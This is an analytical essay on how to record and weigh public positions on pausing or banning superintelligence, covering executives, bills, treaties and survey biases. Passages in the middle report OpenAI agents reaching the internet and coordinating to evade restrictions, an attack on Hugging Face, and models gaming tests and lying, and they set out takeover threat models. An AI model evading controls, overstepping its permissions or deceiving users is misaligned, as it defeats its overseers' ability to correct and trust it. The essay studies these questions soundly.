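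A collector who read only the full headline of Asianet Newsable's article would misrecord Nadella's 2026 position, because it puts Microsoft's chief executive alongside Trump and against Anthropic. The article itself reports that he welcomed Anthropic's approach, while warning that a handful of companies shouldn't control AI.

Amodei's change is the sharpest in the table. In November 2024 he wanted safety measures that would barely affect AI's economic benefits, and less than two years later he was asking the industry to slow down. He says that faster progress and the Hugging Face attack changed his mind. Altman's statements became less alarming, then more alarming. Both company heads softened their language before returning to warnings, so a single quotation from either man could support almost any account of what AI labs believe.

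Business interests may explain part of the remaining divide. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train AI, so a slowdown would threaten its sales. But the divide also reflects who started these companies. Altman published his 2015 warning nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding. People who already expected superintelligence had more reason to start a company devoted to it than people running a social network or a software business.

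### Are the warnings marketing?

The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, suggested in September 2026 that talk of dangerous AI provides "hype & puffery" for companies preparing to sell shares. LeCun, by contrast, called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine," because he thinks they frighten the public and hurt the industry.

LeCun's complaint is sometimes close to Burry's in tone, but he doesn't accuse Amodei of lying. He calls Amodei "deluded" and attributes "paranoia" to people in AI labs who follow effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with AI's dangers. Since a deluded person believes what they're saying, LeCun's interview is evidence against the charge that the warnings are insincere, and it comes from someone with no wish to defend them.

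Other evidence also suggests that the chief executives' fear is sincere. Coxon gave up a job at a leading lab. Forlini cites reporting that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. This doesn't prove what the chief executives believe, but it would be strange if all of them were inventing a fear that their employees really have.

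If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, the largest companies should have used it too, but for years most of them played it down. Lovely observes that Altman also began to play down extinction as OpenAI came closer to profitability. Burry could answer that the warnings helped the labs when they needed attention, became inconvenient when they needed customers, and returned when they needed shareholders. The timing in 2026 fits that account, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public. But the warnings also followed the Hugging Face attack, so the timing alone can't show why they returned.

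Several major AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 percent after Amodei called for a slowdown. This suggests investors saw the proposal as bad for the industry, although Munster thought they had overreacted. The drop is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose shares weren't yet trading and which could gain on its rivals even as the industry lost value. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, rose by nearly 14 percent the same day, possibly because of the alarm.

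Sincere warnings can still bring a commercial advantage through regulation. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called Amodei's proposal a "ninja move" and suggested that it could serve both safety and business. This claim is more plausible than the charge of hype, on which Swoboda and colleagues had found little evidence. It is also easier to check, because people can read the rules a company proposes and ask whom they would hurt. Giving evaluators the same access as employees puts a burden on Anthropic itself. An antitrust exemption would let the leading companies agree on limits, and Dorsey's objection applies to that proposal even if Amodei is sincere.

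## Positions for a pause or a ban

Few people who run AI companies support David Sacks's suggestion that Anthropic and OpenAI simply stop, although some chief executives say they would stop or slow down if everyone else did. Legislators and campaigners go further. Some want America to be the first to pause, and others want to outlaw superintelligence, either permanently or until scientists know how to control it.

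### Pausing if everyone else does

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spoke of slowing down rather than pausing. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down, and Musk had said in December that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. The press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's office, uses all three remarks to help make the case for a different measure, a moratorium on AI data centers.

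The reasoning for pausing only if others do is the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a developer who stops alone only helps its rivals. But if every developer waits for the others to stop first, none will ever stop, even if all of them are sincere. A proposal for a binding agreement would test that sincerity, because a person who holds this position would have little excuse for refusing. Until then, a collector can record Hassabis as "for" a joint pause, but should leave his entry on an American pause blank.

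Companies have also promised to stop if their own models became too dangerous. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" in that case, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development." Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and has since dropped it. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which did interrupt Astra's training for two weeks. But a promise to stop is less useful if the company can't tell when a model has become dangerous, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and were working together to get around its restrictions.

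### Pausing before China does

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called on September 16 for American companies to pause work on the most advanced systems while Congress writes safeguards and the government seeks an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China," according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He compared the AI race to a car heading for a cliff, saying "if you win the race, you fall off the edge."

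The usual objection is that China would keep developing advanced AI. RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026), a hostile column, quotes Daniel Castro, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank: "If the United States stops developing advanced AI, China is unlikely to follow." It also quotes Gary Marcus, who called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "too broad" and said it would guarantee that America was left behind. Marcus had signed the 2023 pause letter, but that letter asked every lab in the world to stop for at least six months.

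Casar replies in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026) that American limits would show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He also says that Chinese models train on American ones, so stopping American frontier development would slow China down too, especially alongside export controls. This is plausible up to a point, since a company can't copy abilities from a model that nobody has built, but Chinese researchers could still make their own discoveries.

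Some supporters of a worldwide halt doubt that an American pause would achieve much on its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Casar's negotiators would then have about that long before China had a lead to protect.

Sanders thinks a treaty is realistic because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached one on nuclear arms despite their differences. "Trump and Xi can do the same," he told a conference in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). The precedent supports a treaty better than it supports one country pausing before the others. Talks on the missiles that the two leaders agreed in 1987 to destroy began in 1981, and America did not give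 up its own missiles during them. Inspectors could also count missiles, whereas an AI treaty would need a way to detect secret training.

### If anyone builds it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques," and with today's understanding of AI, would lead to human extinction. It therefore rejects the idea that any country could win the race to build it, since the outcome would be the same whether an American or a Chinese company got there first.

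Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, summarize the reasoning. An AI's behavior depends on hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than written by engineers. Nobody can reliably read a model's reasons from its weights or adjust them to give it a chosen goal. Meanwhile, AI is getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks. Developers could therefore end up with a system that is far more capable than people and has goals nobody chose. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

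Scher and colleagues argue that developers can't yet control what they train, because users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit loopholes in their tests and lie to users. These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but not that a more capable model would have goals that put it in conflict with humanity. Yann LeCun rejects that further claim. Amodei takes the danger seriously but thinks a year or two of extra work could reduce it greatly, while Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough.

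They don't ask readers to share the book's near certainty. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more. Most gave a lower figure.

Whether a 10 percent risk of extinction is enough to justify a halt also depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose again that each year without advanced AI leads to 20 million deaths. A 20-year halt would then lead to 400 million deaths, or 5 percent of the people now alive, so it would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than five percentage points to save lives on balance. A 40-year halt would have to remove the entire 10 percent just to save as many lives as it lost. Counting future generations makes a long halt far easier to defend, and so does the fact that people could keep using existing AI during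 it. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today could accept the 10 percent figure and still object to a halt of several decades.

The book's thesis is about current techniques, so it supports a prohibition until better ones exist. It doesn't by itself support a permanent ban.

### An agreement led by America and China

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement that would impose such a prohibition worldwide. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training another like it would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialized AI for uses such as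 self-driving cars.

The proposed agreement would monitor chips to address the criticism that nobody could verify a ban. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which few companies make. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would locate existing chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a facility open to inspectors.

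An H100 can do very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

A small unmonitored cluster would pass the lower limit in about a week, so someone with one could carry out a run that needed approval without getting it. Doing anything the agreement bans outright would be slow on such a cluster.

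Better algorithms are a bigger problem. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the legal limit could achieve what takes 100 times as much computing today. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. The agreement therefore also bans some AI research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and that governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These checks are much less convincing than chip inspections, because a few researchers with a new idea leave little for an inspector to find. They admit that the agreement's success against secret projects is hard to predict.

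Progress since then may already have weakened the plan. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI became able to automate much of AI research, governments would also need to control how people run existing models, which would be more invasive. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI itself was contributing to the research.

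Scher and colleagues concede that under their proposal the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, America would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They add that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They reply to the last worry that the present course is worse, because a company that managed to control a superintelligence could leave one to ten people with unrivaled power. They also acknowledge that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign.

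The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Governments might look for a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They might also require that a cautious, globally monitored project build superintelligence.

A skeptic could say that these conditions would never be met, since nobody can build a record of aligning systems that are illegal to build. Researchers could still learn from existing models, but Amodei's comparison with bacteria applies here too, because the weaker the model, the less they may learn from it about a superintelligence. Consensus would also be hard to reach in a field where LeCun and Yoshua Bengio disagree so strongly. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence also requires consensus, but it doesn't specify who would decide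 that scientists had reached it. Unless an agreement specifies who will judge whether its conditions are met, and by what test, its opponents can reasonably suspect that the prohibition would never be lifted.

### Des Browne's security case

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who has worked for years on nuclear disarmament, wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence and then build a coalition of countries for a global ban. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he argues that superintelligence is worse than nuclear weapons in one respect. People stay in control of a bomb because it can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, but building superintelligence would, he says, hand control of the most powerful weapon in history "to the weapon itself."

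Browne also recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He writes that leading AI scientists now say they have no means in sight of controlling AI more intelligent than people. He contrasts the physicists, who had a reassuring answer before the test, with AI companies, which are proceeding without one. He overstates the agreement among scientists, since LeCun expects good engineering to be enough, though LeCun's confidence isn't based on a calculation either.

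Browne concludes from this that a ban is in every country's interest, because no state would want a technology that nobody can control. That holds for governments that agree nobody could control a superintelligence, but a government that expected to control one would see an enormous advantage in having it. A treaty therefore depends on first persuading governments that they couldn't control one.

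### Two bills

On September 8, 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres." The previous December, he had argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal.

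Sobel also signed ControlAI's British statement. His bill puts him under "for" on a ban but doesn't move the other signers.

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and released its text on September 23. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Sanders argues that because the companies themselves admit that they don't fully understand their technology and that it is escaping their control, they shouldn't be free to make it more powerful. He says the decision belongs to the public instead of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." He also said that a driver racing toward a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal," which seems to refer to the executives who want to slow down.

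The table compares his bill with ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft of Sobel's.

| | Sanders and Casar | Sobel (ControlAI's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage British security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
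| Warning signs | Six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Four skills (hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology) and automated AI research |
| What is illegal at that stage | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one trait | Work designed to materially improve one of the skills, or to automate AI research |
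| Maximum prison term | 20 years | Life |
| Penalty for companies | "Corporate death penalty" | A fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

Hacking is another of the six traits in the American bill, according to Reason. The sponsors also say in their summaries that the bill would stop AI from developing biochemical weapons and have regulators remove AI's ability to subvert shutdown commands. "Corporate death penalty" usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

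The American bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying such systems. The new agency would be a Cabinet department advised by scientists, and it would monitor leading models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The ban on superintelligence would remain in force after the pause ended.

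Britain's version has no pause, but its rules on models' skills could have a similar effect. If a company's work materially improves a model's hacking ability, the draft presumes a substantial risk that the work could help to create superintelligence. A company that failed to give that risk due consideration could then be guilty of recklessness, even if it had only meant to make the model better at programming. Good intentions and voluntary safety codes would be no defense to a charge of deliberately developing superintelligence. To limit the harm from these rules, the draft would require ministers to show that the precautions they impose go no further than the threats require. The rules would matter most to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

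Neither bill is close to becoming law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government is considering only narrower measures on national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. Sobel thinks his bill will still "compel the government to reckon with the threats." The American bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

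### Do the definitions catch today's AI?

The sponsors of the American bill changed its main definition before they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that definition, the bill would have banned AGI too, and perhaps existing models, if the UC San Diego academics are right that those models already qualify as AGI. The release that accompanied the finished bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined superintelligence as only AI that "exceeds" humans across "most domains."

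The list of precursor traits largely undoes that change. A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a system with any one of the six would be illegal. In the same release, the sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI." Reason argues that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have.

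The bill's text seems to support that objection. It also conflicts with Casar's assurance that he doesn't want to stop all AI development, since companies couldn't legally keep many of their present models, let alone improve them. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies might be able to alter a model instead of deleting it. But nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one ability while leaving the rest intact. Sobel's draft handles this better because it targets work that improves the skills and doesn't criminalize merely possessing a model that has them.

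A limit on computing, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would be much clearer, and companies would know in advance whether a training run was legal. But it would need frequent revision as algorithms improved, and it might ban a harmless large model while allowing a dangerous small one. Legislators who define superintelligence by what it can do avoid that problem, but they must describe abilities that companies can't measure well.

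### Casar's narrower ban

Early in November, Casar posted "Ban RSI," meaning recursive self-improvement. On a podcast released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. He wanted the ban to apply "until we have better control on the situation." Casar therefore supports a permanent ban on superintelligence and a conditional ban on AI that improves itself, which a collector needs to record as two entries.

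People who fear a sudden jump to superintelligence but don't want to halt everything else could more easily support the narrower bill. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, has already proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A vote on such a bill would show whether he and Casar mean the same thing. The September bill uses the term recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't explain it. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, so a workable law would have to say how much of the research people must still do themselves.

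### Supporters on the left and right

Sanders and Casar are progressives who distrust large companies, and Casar has said he won't gamble anyone's job, freedom or life on a technology that billionaires admit they can't control. Browne and Sobel, both from the Labour Party, talk more about national sovereignty. Sobel told Parliament that we need to "take back control," which was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore objects on moral grounds to building superintelligent machines at all.

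Some staff at AI companies endorsed the American bill because they fear what their industry is building. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." He also said a ban would be a good change "for the foreseeable future," which sounds more like a conditional prohibition than the permanent one he endorsed.

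People with such different reasons can agree on a ban more easily than on who should enforce it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was on the program of the Future of Life Institute's September conference, where Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke, but appearing there doesn't show that a speaker supports Sanders's bill. *Bern notice*, published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, accepts that AI able to evade human control would be a serious threat. It opposes the bill because a Cabinet department would decide which systems could go ahead, and politicians could misuse that power. Sanders sees government oversight as the way to take those decisions away from a few companies. A conservative could support the prohibition and still vote against the bill because of the department.

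## What a count of statements can show

A count of public statements can badly misrepresent what the people on a collector's list think, even if the collector fixed the list in advance, checked every quotation and coded them all consistently. The count includes only people who decided to speak, whereas a pollster tries to get answers from a sample that resembles the whole group.

### Who speaks

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI experts favor a legal ban on superintelligence and 800 oppose it. The supporters feel the matter is urgent, so 30 percent of them state their view publicly. Only 5 percent of the opponents do.

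200 × 0.30 = 60 statements for a ban

800 × 0.05 = 40 statements against

A newspaper could truthfully report that 60 percent of the experts who have spoken publicly want a ban, even if only 20 percent of all experts do. Researchers call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people counted differ from those not counted.

Collecting more statements wouldn't help. If there were 10,000 experts with the same habits, the count would be 600 out of 1,000. The usual margin of error would shrink from about ten percentage points to three, but the figure would be the same and still wrong.

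The size of the error depends on how much more likely one side is to speak. Here opponents outnumber supporters four to one, but supporters speak six times as often, so odds of 1 to 4 among the experts become 6 to 4 among the statements. A collector would need to know that factor of six to work backward, and it can't be found from the statements alone. If opponents spoke six times as often instead, the same 60 supporting statements out of 100 would mean that 90 percent of the experts favored a ban.

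At least 60 of the 1,000 experts favor a ban and at least 40 oppose it, so support is between 6 and 96 percent. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but the count does show that some experts want a ban. The uncertainty is similar but smaller for Congress, where 151 members have no substantial quotations on AI.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10 percent. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something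 to say were more likely to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't show what share of their colleagues agree.

### Who counts, and how often

Some totals include people who are well known for something other than AI. The early count of more than 800 signatures on the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence included royals and commentators as well as AI researchers. Fame also affects whom journalists quote. In Tech Brew (2025), the academics behind a survey of AI researchers at University College London complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views in the field.

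Someone may also be a real expert, but in the wrong subject. A computer scientist can judge whether a training method is likely to work, but a pause also depends on whether other governments would honor it and whether regulators could enforce it. Few lists of AI experts would include the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Only 5 percent of them expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

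Counting the same person more than once is easier to correct. Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the call for a prohibition, so a total of their signatures includes him three times. Collectors can avoid this by matching names across the lists and counting each person once.

It is harder to decide how to count people who speak because someone else did. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, other researchers publicly backed his warning within days. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) adds Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from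 human feedback and saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

These researchers may already have agreed with Coxon. Turner said it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to stop such a disaster, so the resignation probably affected the timing of his statement more than his opinion. But a collector who compared August with September would see a surge of warnings and might conclude that opinion inside the labs had shifted.

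Language models' answers are an extreme case of opinions that aren't independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, whereas the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The paper suggests that the models are probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

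Statisticians can estimate how little such agreement adds. If the errors in any two of n estimates have a correlation of r, the average of all n is about as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between models, 241 models count as about two independent ones (241 / 121). The same reasoning applies to people who have all read the same essay.

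Some writers give certain speakers extra weight. Scher and colleagues introduce Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by calling him "the most cited living scientist." Citations are a fair sign that other researchers have found someone's work useful, but they don't measure skill at forecasting or judgment about laws. A few people also have far more citations than everyone else. The table uses the 1,000 invented experts again, and in its last two rows, one speaker has a million citations and each of the other 99 has 10,000.

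| What the collector adds up | Share for a ban |
|---|---|
| Everyone's opinion | 20% |
| People who have spoken | 60% |
| Statements, if each supporter has made three and each opponent one | 82% |
| Citations of people who have spoken, if the famous one is a supporter | 80% |
| Citations of people who have spoken, if the famous one is an opponent | 30% |

One person's opinion changes the weighted result by 50 points. Weighting by citations doesn't reliably favor the worried side either, since the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave catastrophe a much lower probability than people who had attended conferences on AGI did.

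Weighting by office makes more sense if the aim is to predict what Congress will do, because the Speaker of the House, unlike a new member, can keep a bill from reaching a vote. But each member should count once if the aim is to describe what members think.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys start with a defined group and try to reach all of it or a random sample. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 2,778 responded, about 15 percent.

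One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 respondents. The other participants received different versions of the question rather than skipping it, because AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of three similar versions to check whether the wording mattered. The three medians were all 5 or 10 percent.

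The mean, 16 percent, is much higher than the median, 5 percent, because a minority gave very large numbers. Five people who answered 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 percent would produce the same two figures. A campaigner can defensibly summarize the survey as either "researchers put the risk at 16 percent" or "the typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent".

Most of the people invited didn't answer, so the survey also has a selection problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. Grace's reply is fairly strong. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still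 5 percent. A high response rate among people who already cared about extinction can't explain that result.

Grace also found that women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their low response rate would have made the group look less worried than it was.

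Another objection is that AI researchers have no proven ability to forecast extinction, however well a survey samples them. Grace largely accepts this and recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. But people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried, and a survey can test that claim even if all its forecasts are wrong.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Of the 19,874 people invited, 2,052 replied, about 10 percent, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median on the same question doubled to 10 percent and the mean rose to 18.3 percent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues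 from which AI Impacts took the names of people to invite.

The survey also asked what global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Someone who had read only the open letters of the past few years would not have expected such an even split. The arithmetic of the 1,000 experts applies here too. If researchers who wanted a slower pace had been twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 20 percent. Grace's checks make such a large difference in response rates unlikely for the questions on extinction, but they don't test the question on pace directly.

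The answers also came before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The publication Cybernews ran a newer but much smaller survey of 103 researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. For the most advanced systems, 39.2 percent wanted slower development, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the present pace. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the share of researchers overall who want a halt could plausibly be from about 9 to 23 percent.

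Fifty-five percent of the Cybernews respondents wanted a slowdown or a halt, compared with the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in 2024. The gap may reflect a change in opinion over two years, differences between the two groups of researchers, or the different questions they were asked. Cybernews asked only about frontier systems and what should happen to them, while the earlier survey asked which pace would make people optimistic. Neither result shows how many researchers want to ban superintelligence.

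### What the wording does

The University College London survey shows how far an answer can depend on the question. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent named a threat to human existence. The article calls this a corrective to media hype. But the answers were scattered, and even malicious use, the most common worry it lists, drew only 11 percent, while jobs drew 7. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance could still name cyberattacks first, because they are happening now. The survey's response rate was 4 percent, according to Grace, who runs the rival survey.

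"Catastrophe" is another word to check. In June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed. The examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad enough computer virus could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these figures don't belong in a table of P(doom). The 272 answers also aren't independent. They were collected by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers in between, so that experts can influence one another.

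Some survey questions leave it unclear what a yes answer means. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the security think tank IST, reports that 61 percent of the national security practitioners surveyed thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was "at or above the threshold they would set" for continuing to push for American leadership. They seem to have considered the risk too high to justify continuing, but a collector would need the original question before recording anyone as favoring a slowdown.

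Polls of the public vary too. The September 2026 Data for Progress poll, which combined a pause and a ban in one question, found 68 percent in favor and 25 percent opposed, according to Common Dreams. Within days, a poll of 2,064 adults for Politico about pausing AI development to reduce risks found 48 percent in favor, while 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Support was 63 percent among Republicans in the first poll and 44 percent on the right in the second. Limiting the pause to "advanced" AI and pairing it with the ban may have made the first proposal easier to accept.

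### An audience at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, and the two men polled the audience before and after. Before the lecture, the 89 people who completed both surveys put the probability of extinction or a similar loss of power at 50.5 percent on average, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

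Kestin and Soares say the gap probably reflects who chose to attend, among other things. They asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, an assumption that was not part of the 2023 survey. People chose from seven ranges, and the analysis used the midpoint of each, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million counted as 2.5 percent. More than two years of progress in AI also separated the surveys.

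Another of their questions gives a cleaner comparison. Before the lecture, 93 percent of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 people at the lecture were undergraduates, and opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but a difference of 53 points is hard to explain without self-selection, since people who dismiss the danger rarely attend a lecture about it.

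After an hour of talk and questions, the average rose to 56.9 percent. Newcomers changed their estimates most, and of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised theirs and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. If Kestin and Soares had polled people only as they left, they couldn't have separated the effect of the talk from the views of the kind of people who came. The same problem can arise when a campaign briefs people on extinction and then asks for their signatures.

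### Statements and votes

A roll-call vote gives a more complete record than a search for quotations can, because nearly every member, including those who have said nothing publicly, has to answer the same question on the same day. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

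The result still doesn't show that 99 senators like state AI laws. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Others may have wanted to protect particular laws in their own states, or objected to blocking state rules when no federal ones existed to replace them. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, describes "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing." That fits the Senate vote well, and many of the 99 could still support a federal bill that overrides state laws.

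The vote did not reflect a settled position, and Republican leaders haven't given up the idea of overriding state laws. A year later, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that doing so would be "the foundation of anything we do."

Comparing a senator's statements with their votes works best when both concern the same proposition. If a senator says states must remain free to regulate AI and then votes to stop them, the statement didn't predict the vote. That doesn't prove the senator lied, since the bill may have included other provisions. The comparison can't yet be made for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, because Congress hasn't voted on either.

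### Following the money

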